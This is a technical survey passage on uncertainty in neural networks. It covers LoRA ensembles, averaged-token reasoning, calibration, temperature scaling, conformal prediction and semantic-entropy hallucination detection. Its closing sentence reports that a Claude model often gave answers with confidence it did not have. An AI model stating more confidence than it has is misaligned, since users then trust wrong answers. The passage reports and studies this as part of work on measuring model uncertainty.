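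IVON can also train LoRA matrices. *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.8% better accuracy and 4.6% better calibration error than with AdamW for Llama-2 with 7 billion weights. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) reports that IVON also beats Laplace-LoRA and BLoB. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) tests the largest models. On mathematics problems with the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5, its method reached 51.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 5.8%, better than a Laplace approximation and BLoB. That comparison did not include IVON, so it is unclear which method is best.

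Sommer and Rügamer consider the benefit clearest when a language model acts as a classifier, as in medical triage, and still unclear for open-ended text. They cite an experiment that sampled 218 million of Llama 3's 8 billion weights. The model became better at detecting unfamiliar text, but its loss on English text rose from 4.20 to 4.40.

Adapters that share one pre-trained model also share most of its errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this by training small language models together for part of a run and then separately. Splitting halfway removed about 63% of the disagreement found between fully independent runs. Splitting after 62.5% of training removed about 70%, according to their fitted formula, and LoRA pairs trained from that point disagreed only a quarter to half as much as the pairs split there. The LoRA pairs therefore had roughly 8% to 15% of the disagreement between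 independent models, so a LoRA ensemble can look confident mainly because its members share the same training history.

Independent models disagree less as they grow, but the error they share seems to fall faster. In one family of public models, the fitted trends imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by 31% and the shared error by 42%. Disagreement within an ensemble would then reflect a growing share of the epistemic uncertainty, though this estimate depends on how much of the loss is irreducible. In most comparisons on ordinary text, one larger model with the same total number of weights still had a lower loss than the ensemble.

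## Inference cost, scale and where large models place randomness

Keeping a distribution requires extra computation every time someone uses a network, and with large models the amount largely determines which methods people adopt. The table gives this amount in deterministic forward passes. Passes that don't depend on each other can run in parallel, so the third column gives the number that have to run one after another.

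| Method | Computation, in passes | Passes in sequence | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only pass | 1 | 1 | one number per weight and activation |
| Variance propagation, diagonal | 2.0 to 2.9 | 1, but slower | about twice as much |
| M draws of the weights | M | 1 | a mean and a variance per weight |
| Ensemble of K networks | K | 1 | K sets of weights |
| Mean-field inference in a deep Boltzmann machine | 25 to 50 | 25 to 50 | one set of weights |
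| Gibbs sampling, S sweeps | about 2S | at least 2S | one set of weights, one state per chain |
| Diffusion or flow model, T steps | T | T | one set of weights |

The range for variance propagation comes from timings by Wieczorek and colleagues. Their mean network took 0.9 to 1.0 times as long as one pass with randomly drawn weights, so drawing the weights adds little. The Gibbs figure is calculated by counting each sweep as two passes, since a sweep uses every connection once in each direction. In the jumping-house example, the random walk needs about 5,500 sweeps, or about 11,000 passes, to move from one explanation to the other.

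The methods serve different purposes. Weight samples and ensembles improve a prediction, Gibbs sampling and mean-field inference estimate hidden states, and a diffusion model produces one new example.

These counts also assume processors built for matrix multiplication. A circuit that produces random bits physically could greatly reduce the resources needed for a Gibbs sweep, and Raiko and colleagues mention chips, such as IBM's SyNAPSE, that output only binary values. But pass counts don't measure energy use. Energy estimates from a simulated circuit depend on assumptions about its components, so showing a saving requires measuring the energy a working chip uses, including the energy spent moving data on and off it.

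### Why transformers can't store full covariances

A transformer that reads $L$ tokens with $d$ features each has $Ld$ activations per layer. Covariances between features within each token take $Ld^2$ numbers, and covariances between all activations take $L^2d^2$. Wieczorek and colleagues give the example of an image transformer with $L = 196$ patches and $d = 768$ features.

| What one layer stores | Numbers | At 4 bytes each |
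|---|---|---|
| Means | 150,528 | 0.6 MB |
| Means and variances | 301,056 | 1.2 MB |
| Covariances within each patch | 116 million | 0.46 GB |
| All covariances | 22.7 billion | 91 GB |

Using symmetry would halve the numbers in the last two rows, which doesn't help much. Longer inputs make the problem worse. For a language model reading 10,000 tokens with 4,096 features each, the full covariance matrix has 41 million times as many entries as the list of means.

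The weights pose the same problem. A full covariance matrix for the 26 million weights of a ResNet-50 would take about 2,700 terabytes, so methods that model uncertainty in every weight usually store only variances.

### Why deterministic hidden layers won

Besides the many passes needed to estimate an average, random hidden units are more expensive to train.

Raiko and colleagues compared ways of training random units on handwritten digit classification, using networks with two hidden layers of 200 units. A deterministic network had a test error of 1.51%. The best method for random units had an error of 1.63% with 20 samples per training example and 1.82% with one. That method draws a 0 or a 1 in the forward pass and uses the slope of the sigmoid in the backward pass, so its gradient is biased. An unbiased score-function gradient gave an error of 7.85%. On this task, randomness made training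 take more computation without improving accuracy, since each image has only one correct label.

Deterministic layers also let a language model train on every position in a text at once. The correct tokens are known during training, so one parallel pass can predict each token from the true tokens before it. If the model had to draw random hidden states at one position before processing the next, it would have to process the text in order during training.

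The third advantage of an autoregressive model is that it has no partition function to estimate, because each of its conditional distributions adds up to 1 by construction. A softmax over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens requires a sum of 150,000 terms, and the probability of a 1,000-token text is the product of 1,000 softmax outputs. Normalizing a Boltzmann machine over all 1,000-token texts would require a sum of $150{,}000^{1000}$ terms.

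### Random tokens at the output

Large language models are still random, but the randomness enters at the output. At each step, deterministic layers compute a probability for every token, and the sampler draws one token. Its embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network) becomes part of the next input. All later tokens depend on the sampled token, so it acts like a random hidden unit that they share.

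A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The sampler divides the scores by the temperature before the softmax, so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04 at a temperature of 0.6. At zero temperature the sampler always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If only the answer matters, the reasoning tokens $t$ are latent variables, and the exact probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

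$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, t).$$

This sum has the same form as the sum over hidden states in a sigmoid belief network and is just as intractable. Sampling one chain gives one draw from the correct distribution of answers. Sampling many chains and counting their answers gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the sum.

### Random noise at the input

A flow model draws its noise at the start and then follows a deterministic path. During training, it sees mixtures of noise $\epsilon$ and data $y$,

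$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,y,$$

and learns the average direction from $z_t$ towards the data. As *Flowing with Confidence* explains, this velocity is a conditional mean over all the endpoints that could lie ahead. The network inside the model therefore outputs only means, yet the model as a whole can still produce several different answers.

The example whose right answers are $+1$ and $-1$ shows how. With standard Gaussian noise, the mean endpoint given $z_t$ is

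$$\hat y = \tanh\!\left(\frac{t\,z_t}{(1-t)^2}\right),$$

and the velocity is $(\hat y - z_t)/(1-t)$. At $t = 0$ the mean endpoint is 0, the same useless answer that squared error gives. Later on, a point slightly above zero is more likely to have come from $+1$, and the velocity carries it there. Positive starting noise ends at $+1$ and negative noise at $-1$, so each answer appears half the time.

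This works only if the model takes enough steps. Starting from a noise value of 0.5, a single step lands on 0, two equal steps give 0.46, and four give 0.9999. The model must keep recomputing the mean as the set of plausible endpoints narrows, and each recomputation requires a full network pass. The experiments in *Flowing with Confidence* use about 5 to 50 steps. Diffusion samplers that also add fresh noise at each step still need one pass per step, and drawing the noise takes almost no compute.

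### Carrying variance along the flow

A flow model gives no indication of which of its samples are bad. Five networks or five random runs would provide one at five times the cost. *Flowing with Confidence* gets a signal from a single run:

1. Selected layers treat their weights as Gaussian, and a small extra network sets the size of the noise from the current position and time.
2. Formulas carry the mean and the variance through the layers to the velocity.
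3. The sample follows the mean velocity, and the method later turns the variances recorded along the way into a score.

The method added 0.3% more arithmetic operations for a digit generator and 8% more for a model of crystal structures. On a two-dimensional toy problem, it required 3.22 times as much computation as an ordinary flow, because the additions were large compared with the tiny network. Its samples were as good as an ordinary flow's on crystals and better on digits and the toy problem.

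The variance rises where the flow is about to settle on one outcome, such as near $z = 0$ in the $\pm 1$ example. Adding noise to a crystal when its variance peaked raised the share of successful edits by 6 to 17 percentage points compared with adding it at a random time. The variance can also guide where to place the sampling steps, and 30 steps placed this way gave crystals as good as 50 evenly spaced ones.

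The score was less successful at identifying individual samples. The table shows average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve). A random ranking would have an average precision about equal to the proportion of target samples in the data.

| Ranking method | Runs | Toy problem | Digits | Crystals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Best score computed without labels | 1 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
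| Best score trained on labelled outcomes | 1 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 5 | 0.55 | 0.11 | – |

Without labels, the score matched an ensemble on the toy problem but was no better than chance on digits and only slightly better than chance on crystals. Training on known outcomes helped, although the ensemble still did best on digits. The method adds almost no computation on larger models, but users cannot yet rely on its variance to decide which realistic samples to discard.

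### Passing on the average token

What would happen if a language model passed on a mean instead of a sampled token? Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, tried this with existing models and no further training. During the reasoning phase, the next input is the probability-weighted average of the token embeddings,

$$\tilde e = \sum_k p_k e_k,$$

taken over the 10 or 15 most probable tokens. The model returns to ordinary tokens for its answer.

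Zhang and colleagues justify the method by replacing, at each step, the average over reasoning tokens with a single evaluation at the average token. The same substitution, applied from layer to layer, turns a sigmoid belief network into an ordinary network. It would be exact if the later probabilities depended linearly on the token's embedding, but in a transformer the dependence is nonlinear.

On four mathematics and science benchmarks, the reported average accuracy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, rose from 83.8% to 86.3%, and its correct solutions became 11.6% shorter. The reported gain for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was 1.7 points, with 22.4% fewer tokens. An averaged token takes about as much computation as an ordinary one, so using fewer tokens reduces the total computation.

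Part of the gain came from a separate stopping rule, which ends the reasoning after a long run of confident steps. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, QwQ scored 76.9% with ordinary sampling, which had no such rule, 73.3% with averaged tokens alone, and 83.3% with averaged tokens and the stopping rule. Zhang and colleagues also reported the best of several settings for their method, and the lengths cover only correctly solved problems.

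In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) did not find the same advantage. The table gives average scores for three models, each with 32 billion weights, on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Sampled tokens | Averaged tokens | Averaged tokens with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.6 | 78.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
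| QwQ | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

Averaging without noise was worse than sampling for all three models. (Here the reasoning stops when the end marker becomes the most probable token.)

### Why the average turns into a single token

Researchers hoped that averaged tokens would let a model follow several lines of reasoning at once. Wu and colleagues found that the predictions after an averaged token were nearly identical to those after its most probable component alone. They also averaged two tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Both continuations were visible in the first two or three layers, but the weaker one faded in later layers. The next average therefore starts from the stronger path, and the process ends up close to greedy decoding.

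*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) replaced single averaged tokens in QwQ with their most probable component. The internal states with and without the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. But the mixing weights had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, about that of a 95.5% to 4.5% split. Most steps therefore had almost nothing to average, so the balanced mixtures are a better test of whether averaging changes the internal states.

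Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, tested an input that mixed the embeddings of three words for things with obvious colours, such as blood, grass and sky, weighted 50%, 25% and 25%. When asked for the colour, a model that preserved the mixture would give red a probability of 50%, but the average probability was 99.5%.

Backour then compared trained models with untrained copies of the same architecture, on a scale from 0 for a hard switch at 50% to 1 for a perfectly preserved mixture. A Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion weights scored 0.63, against 0.82 for its untrained copies. The version with 27 billion weights scored 0.13, against 0.61 for its untrained copies. Training causes much of the collapse, and the collapse was worse in larger models in both model families tested.

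Even a network that carried mixtures through its layers perfectly would have trouble at the softmax. Suppose two branches, A and B, are each 99% sure of their own continuation, and the current mixture is 60% A and 40% B. The correct average gives A's continuation a probability of 0.598, but averaging the scores and then applying the softmax gives 0.71. Feeding that result back as the new share of A gives 0.88 after one more step and 0.97 after two.

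With $u$ as the weight on A minus the weight on B, the update in the symmetric case is

$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{L\,u_t}{2}\right),$$

where $L$ measures how differently the branches rank the two continuations. This is the mean-field equation for a magnet. Above $L = 2$ the larger component takes over, and below it every mixture drifts towards 50/50, which also erases the original proportions. In Backour's measurements on pretrained models, $L$ was mostly above 2. Sampling has neither problem. Across many runs, 60% would follow A and 40% would follow B, and each run would continue from a token of a kind the model has seen in training.

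Models can learn to use continuous states if they train with them from the start. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Coconut, a method that feeds the last hidden state back as the next input, on a graph-search task. In pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut, removing the continuous steps lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, because the models had found a shortcut to the answer. In a two-layer model trained from scratch, removing those steps cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%, and the continuous states showed signs of holding several possible next steps. These were small models on an artificial task, so it is unclear whether models would still learn this in large-scale training.

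### Adding the noise back

Wu and colleagues restored randomness by adding an independent random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each token's probability. With this noise, each token's chance of having the largest total equals its original probability. They then divided the totals by a temperature and applied a softmax to get new mixing weights. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and receive noise of 0.2 and 1.5, a temperature of 0.5 puts 86% of the weight on the less probable token.

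This raised accuracy by 3 to 7 points over plain averaging, but by only 0.4 to 1.1 points over ordinary sampling (see the table of benchmark scores). The noise randomly determines the leading token, and the model's output depends mostly on that token, so the method behaves much like sampling and the rest of the mixture adds little.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, also needs randomness, because a model that always reasons in the same way can't discover a better way. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, added Gaussian noise to averaged tokens during this training. The resulting models were about as accurate on a single attempt as models trained the ordinary way, and they solved a larger share of problems at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32). They worked best with ordinary tokens at test time.

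Much of the pass@32 advantage of training with averaged tokens comes from avoiding the harm that ordinary training does to the model. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a Llama model with 3 billion weights had a pass@32 of 82.0% before training, 78.7% after ordinary training on similar problems and 82.2% after training with averaged tokens. In the most extreme case, training an 8-billion-weight Llama on easier problems with ordinary tokens cut its greedy accuracy on the 500 problems from 44.4% to 20.2%, while its accuracy after training with averaged tokens was 44.7%.

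Later methods also help more over many attempts than on a single one. *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines Gumbel noise with reinforcement learning. Compared with training on ordinary tokens, it gained 0.13 points on a single attempt and 2.19 points on pass@32. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) mixes about 12,000 learned vectors instead of 150,000 token embeddings, which reduces the computation in each reasoning step. With a 1.5-billion-weight model, this method had the highest pass@32, 86.2%, but its single-attempt accuracy was 57.3%, against 61.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

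Their measurements also contradict the claim that averaging saves tokens. After reinforcement learning, the model used an average of 5,298 tokens with ordinary reasoning, 6,517 with SofT-GRPO and 6,073 with the new method. Without any training, it used 10,483 with averaged tokens and 10,033 with ordinary ones.

The best single-attempt results come from a method that keeps real samples. *Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) draws several tokens independently at each step and averages only those. If the model is certain, the draws are all the same and the result is an ordinary token. With reinforcement learning, the method had the best or joint-best accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons. For a model with 7 billion weights, its average over six mathematics benchmarks was 41.6%, compared with 37.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 40.3% for Wu and colleagues' noisy averaging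 without training.

But the comparison limited every response to 4,096 tokens. Under this limit, the smaller of the two models scored 10.2% on AIME 2024 without training. Koriagin and colleagues measured 30.6% for the same model on the same test when they allowed longer responses, which averaged about 16,000 tokens. A method that shortens the reasoning therefore gains accuracy just by finishing within the limit, and Tang and colleagues' responses were shorter. It is not known whether the advantage would remain under a much higher limit.

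Other researchers use mixtures only to improve training. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) uses them to widen exploration during reinforcement learning and then decodes ordinary tokens. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) blends the model's own averaged predictions with the embeddings of the correct tokens during supervised fine-tuning. It computes all the averages in one parallel pass over a known text, avoiding the slow step-by-step generation that reinforcement learning on averaged tokens requires.

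## How well the resulting uncertainty holds up in predictions

Extra passes through a network are worth the computation only if the resulting uncertainty helps someone decide which predictions to trust. Researchers test this in several ways, and a method can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Calibration, log loss and ranking

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

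$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

where $\hat Y$ is the chosen label, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat P$ the confidence. Of the predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual measure of how far a classifier falls short is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

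$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Log loss, or negative log-likelihood, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Its expected value is lowest when the classifier outputs the true probabilities. A classifier can therefore lower it by becoming better calibrated or by separating easy inputs from hard ones.

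In selective prediction, the classifier answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Tests measure its coverage, which is the share of inputs it can answer at a given error rate. Tests on unfamiliar inputs usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Assigning scores at random would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

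The table compares three invented two-class classifiers that are each right on 80% of inputs. B and C are right on 99% of one half of the inputs and 61% of the other.

| Classifier | Confidence on the two halves | Calibration error | Log loss | Error when answering only the more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% and 80% | 0 | 0.50 | 20% |
| B | 99% and 61% | 0 | 0.36 | 1% |
| C | 99.9% and 90% | 15 points | 0.52 | 1% |

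A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to check. C is badly calibrated and has the worst log loss, yet it ranks its answers as well as B does. Rescaling would correct C's confidence but could not make A's useful for choosing which answers to check.

In real networks too, calibration can improve without coverage improving. Wieczorek and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the calibration error of a very small image transformer on CIFAR-10 from 6.9 to 1.1 percentage points, but its coverage at an error rate of 0.5% stayed at about 17%.

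### From overconfident to underconfident classifiers

In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The residual network was more accurate but far too confident, with a calibration error of 16.5%. Most of the networks they tested had calibration errors between 4% and 10%.

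Guo and colleagues found that greater depth and width, batch normalisation and weaker weight decay were all associated with worse calibration, though they don't claim to have shown causes. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still reduce the training loss by becoming more confident. For example, raising the correct label's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss from 0.010 to 0.001. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by the test log loss.

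Image classifiers are no longer generally overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a larger calibration error (9.4% against 3.8%). Label smoothing, which many recent training recipes use, probably contributes to the underconfidence. If the training target for the correct label is 0.9 instead of 1, the network is trained to output 0.9 even for images it always gets right.

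Models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions, can be even more underconfident. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), their raw similarity scores give nearly uniform probabilities.

Results on ImageNet may not carry over to other kinds of images. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers on four medical datasets, regardless of model generation.

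### ReLU networks far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019, in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, that some overconfidence comes from the network's architecture. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If we multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, each class score changes linearly with $\alpha$. Unless two classes tie for the largest slope, the gap between the top score and the rest grows without limit, and the top class's softmax probability approaches 1.

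If the gap between two classes' scores is $0.1\alpha$, the confidence is 73% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 100$, even though the second input is further from the training data. Dividing the scores by 2 only raises the $\alpha$ at which confidence reaches 99.995% to 200.

Random weights can prevent this overconfidence. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to keep the confidence below 1. The standard deviation of the gap then grows with $\alpha$ too. If the mean and standard deviation are both $0.1\alpha$, the averaged probability approaches 84%, the chance that a Gaussian with equal mean and standard deviation is positive. The mean network with the same weights still approaches 100%, so the overconfidence in this case comes from passing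 on only means.

Pixel values are limited, so no real image is infinitely far from the training data. The theorem explains why distance alone doesn't make a ReLU network less confident, but it doesn't determine how confident the network will be on a particular unfamiliar photograph.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the class scores by a number $T$, chosen to minimise the log loss on held-out data. If a two-class network assigns 95% probability to its predicted class, $T = 2$ lowers this to 81%. Values below 1 raise confidence, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends them for underconfident models.

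Dividing by $T$ never changes which class has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same. Log loss on the held-out data used to choose $T$ can't get worse, because $T = 1$ is one of the options. The method doesn't guarantee good calibration on new data, but there is strong empirical evidence for it when those data resemble the held-out set. Calibration error fell from 16.5% to 1.3% for Guo and colleagues' residual network, and from 9.4% to 1.6% for Hekler and colleagues' ConvNeXt. More flexible corrections can do worse. One that applied a full matrix to the 100 class scores overfitted the held-out data and raised the residual network's calibration error to 25.5%.

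Calibration also makes the confidences of different models comparable. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses this to estimate which of several models is most likely to be right on a given problem.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), replaces a single answer by a set of possible answers. A common version for classifiers goes as follows:

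1. Set aside labelled examples that played no part in training, for instance 99 of them.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the correct label.
3. For a target of 90%, take the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new input, return every label whose own score is at most 0.85, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the network gives four labels probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

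The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks. It is therefore among the lowest 90 with at least 90% probability, in which case the set contains the correct label. This holds for any network, however badly calibrated, and needs no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution.

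But the 90% is an average over all inputs. If rare cases make up 5% of the data, the guarantee still holds when the sets contain the right label for 94% of common cases but only 14% of rare ones. A useless network can also satisfy it by returning nearly every label every time. If the inputs change after step 3, the counting argument no longer applies.

### Ensembles and sampling under shifted data

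Temperature scaling has the same weakness. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) points out that the method has no mechanism for improving calibration on shifted data, because $T$ stays fixed when the inputs change.

The classic comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), tested trained networks on increasingly rotated, blurred and noisy images, and on text and advertising data. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the test data moved further from the training data, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually carry over to the shifted data. Ensembles did best on most measures, and about five networks seemed to be enough. Variational inference looked promising on small images but was hard to get working on ImageNet.

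Separately trained networks agree where the data constrain them but can extrapolate differently elsewhere, so averaging their predictions lowers confidence where the data provide little constraint. This fails when the networks make the same error.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that networks sampled from the posterior with a very accurate but computationally demanding method were less robust to some shifts than an ordinary trained network. They attribute this to inputs that never vary during training, such as the corner pixels in images of handwritten digits, which are always black. The training data provide no information about the weights attached to these pixels, so the weights remain as random under the posterior as under the prior. If 100 such weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 and noise sets all 100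 pixels to 1, they add random error with a standard deviation of 1 to the next layer's sum. In ordinary training, weight decay shrinks these weights to nearly zero, so the noise does no harm. Representing uncertainty about the weights more accurately can therefore make predictions worse if the prior is poorly suited to inputs unlike the training data.

Hekler and colleagues' newer deterministic models became better calibrated under shift, which at first seems to contradict the rule that shift makes calibration worse. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, their calibration errors fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while the older models' errors rose by 1.6 to 5.1. On artificially corrupted images, the newer models' errors also fell as the corruption became more severe.

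Most of this is probably two errors cancelling. Suppose a model is right on 86% of familiar images with an average confidence of 77%, and blurring reduces these figures to 66% and 65%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 1 because the model was underconfident to begin with, and its confidence then fell by only 12 points while its accuracy fell by 20. If temperature scaling had first raised the confidence on familiar images to 86%, confidence on the blurred images might be 75%, and the gap would be 9 points again. Hekler and colleagues observed that temperature scaling can worsen calibration on corrupted images in this way. For EVA, it increased the calibration error by 1.8 points at the second most severe level of corruption and by 3.4 points at the most severe.

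### Whether one pass is enough

Some methods are designed to make a single deterministic pass sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. SNGP (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) limits how much each layer can stretch or squeeze distances, so that an unusual image doesn't end up with the same features as a familiar one. A final layer based on a Gaussian process then gives less certain predictions as the features move away from those of the training data. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segù and colleagues, 2021) tested several such methods and found that they detected unfamiliar inputs well but were poorly calibrated under gradual shifts in the data.

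*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* reports that GAPA, which adds variances to a frozen network, matches or beats other methods for already trained networks at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Detection is easier for such methods because distance from stored data can rank inputs well even if it doesn't correspond to any probability of error.

On data similar to the training data, a single pass through the network is often enough to estimate uncertainty. Thompson and colleagues compared methods on eight small regression datasets and ranked them by log loss. The average rank was 2.63 for an ensemble, 2.75 for both their single-pass characteristic-function method and diagonal variance propagation, and 4.63 for dropout with 100 passes. The ensemble needed 1.9 times as much computation per prediction as the characteristic-function method.

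Their image results, all on familiar data, show how much the choice of task matters. Each method is used only as a final layer on the same frozen network, and the figures are calibration errors in percentage points.

| Final layer | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deterministic | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Ensemble | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| Laplace approximation | 29.3 | 1.3 |
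| Characteristic functions | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The Laplace approximation is the best method on one dataset and by far the worst on the other. The ensemble does worse than a single deterministic layer on both, perhaps because its members all receive the same features, which limits how much they can disagree. These results don't cover distribution shift, where the case for full ensembles is strongest.

### Likelihoods on unfamiliar images

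Checking for low likelihood under a generative model can fail to detect unfamiliar images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019) by training a normalising flow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and then testing it on photographs of house numbers. The model assigned about 3.5 bits per dimension to new CIFAR-10 images and 2.4 to the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the house numbers were more likely under the model, by more than 3,000 bits per image. Variational autoencoders and autoregressive models also assigned higher likelihoods to the unfamiliar images.

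This can happen even when a model fits its training data perfectly. Suppose each of the 3,072 pixel values in the training images is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. The average log-density is $-1.42$ nats per pixel value for familiar images. It is $-1.04$ for unfamiliar images with the same mean but a variance of 0.25, because their values stay nearer the peak. An unfamiliar image therefore has a total log-density about 1,150 nats higher than a familiar one, on average, although the model would almost never generate it. Nalisnick and colleagues give a similar explanation for the house numbers, whose pixels have a similar mean to those of CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance.

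In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) add that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels are related. These relations are much the same in all natural images, and they make smooth images easy to predict, whatever the images show.

Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed flagging images whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. This is more reliable for a batch of images than for a single one. Other remedies compare the likelihood with a second number that measures how simple the image is. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide the likelihood by the likelihood under a second model, which is trained on randomly altered images and learns mostly about backgrounds. This raised the AUROC from 0.09 to 0.99 for telling handwritten digits from the clothing images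 the original model was trained on. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2020) use the size of the image after ordinary file compression instead of a second model.

These corrections rely on assumptions about how unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because density depends on how we represent the data. If a quantity $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the values 0.1 and 0.9 have equal density. If we record the same quantity as $x^2$, the first has nine times the density of the second.

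### Confidence in a language model's answer

The probability a language model gives a sentence differs from the probability that the sentence is true. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the sentence has a probability of only 0.12, even if every likely alternative states the same fact.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, measure uncertainty over meanings rather than wordings. They sample several answers to a question, use a language model to check which answers imply each other, group those answers, and compute the entropy over the groups. For example, if ten answers to a question about the capital of Australia include five of "Canberra", four of "It's Canberra" and one of "Sydney", the entropy is 0.94 nats over wordings and 0.33 nats over meanings.

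Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings. It needs many generations per question, and it detects only errors that vary between samples, because the semantic entropy is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage takes much less computation. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the percentage is only more generated text, and that training teaches a model how people express confidence rather than how often the model is right. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares stated confidence with confidence computed from token probabilities for the same answers about degraded images. In the two small models it studies,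 the token probabilities carried information about errors that the stated confidence lacked. The paper also notes that temperature scaling can't create such information where there is none, which is the problem with classifier A. Large models have related faults. Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

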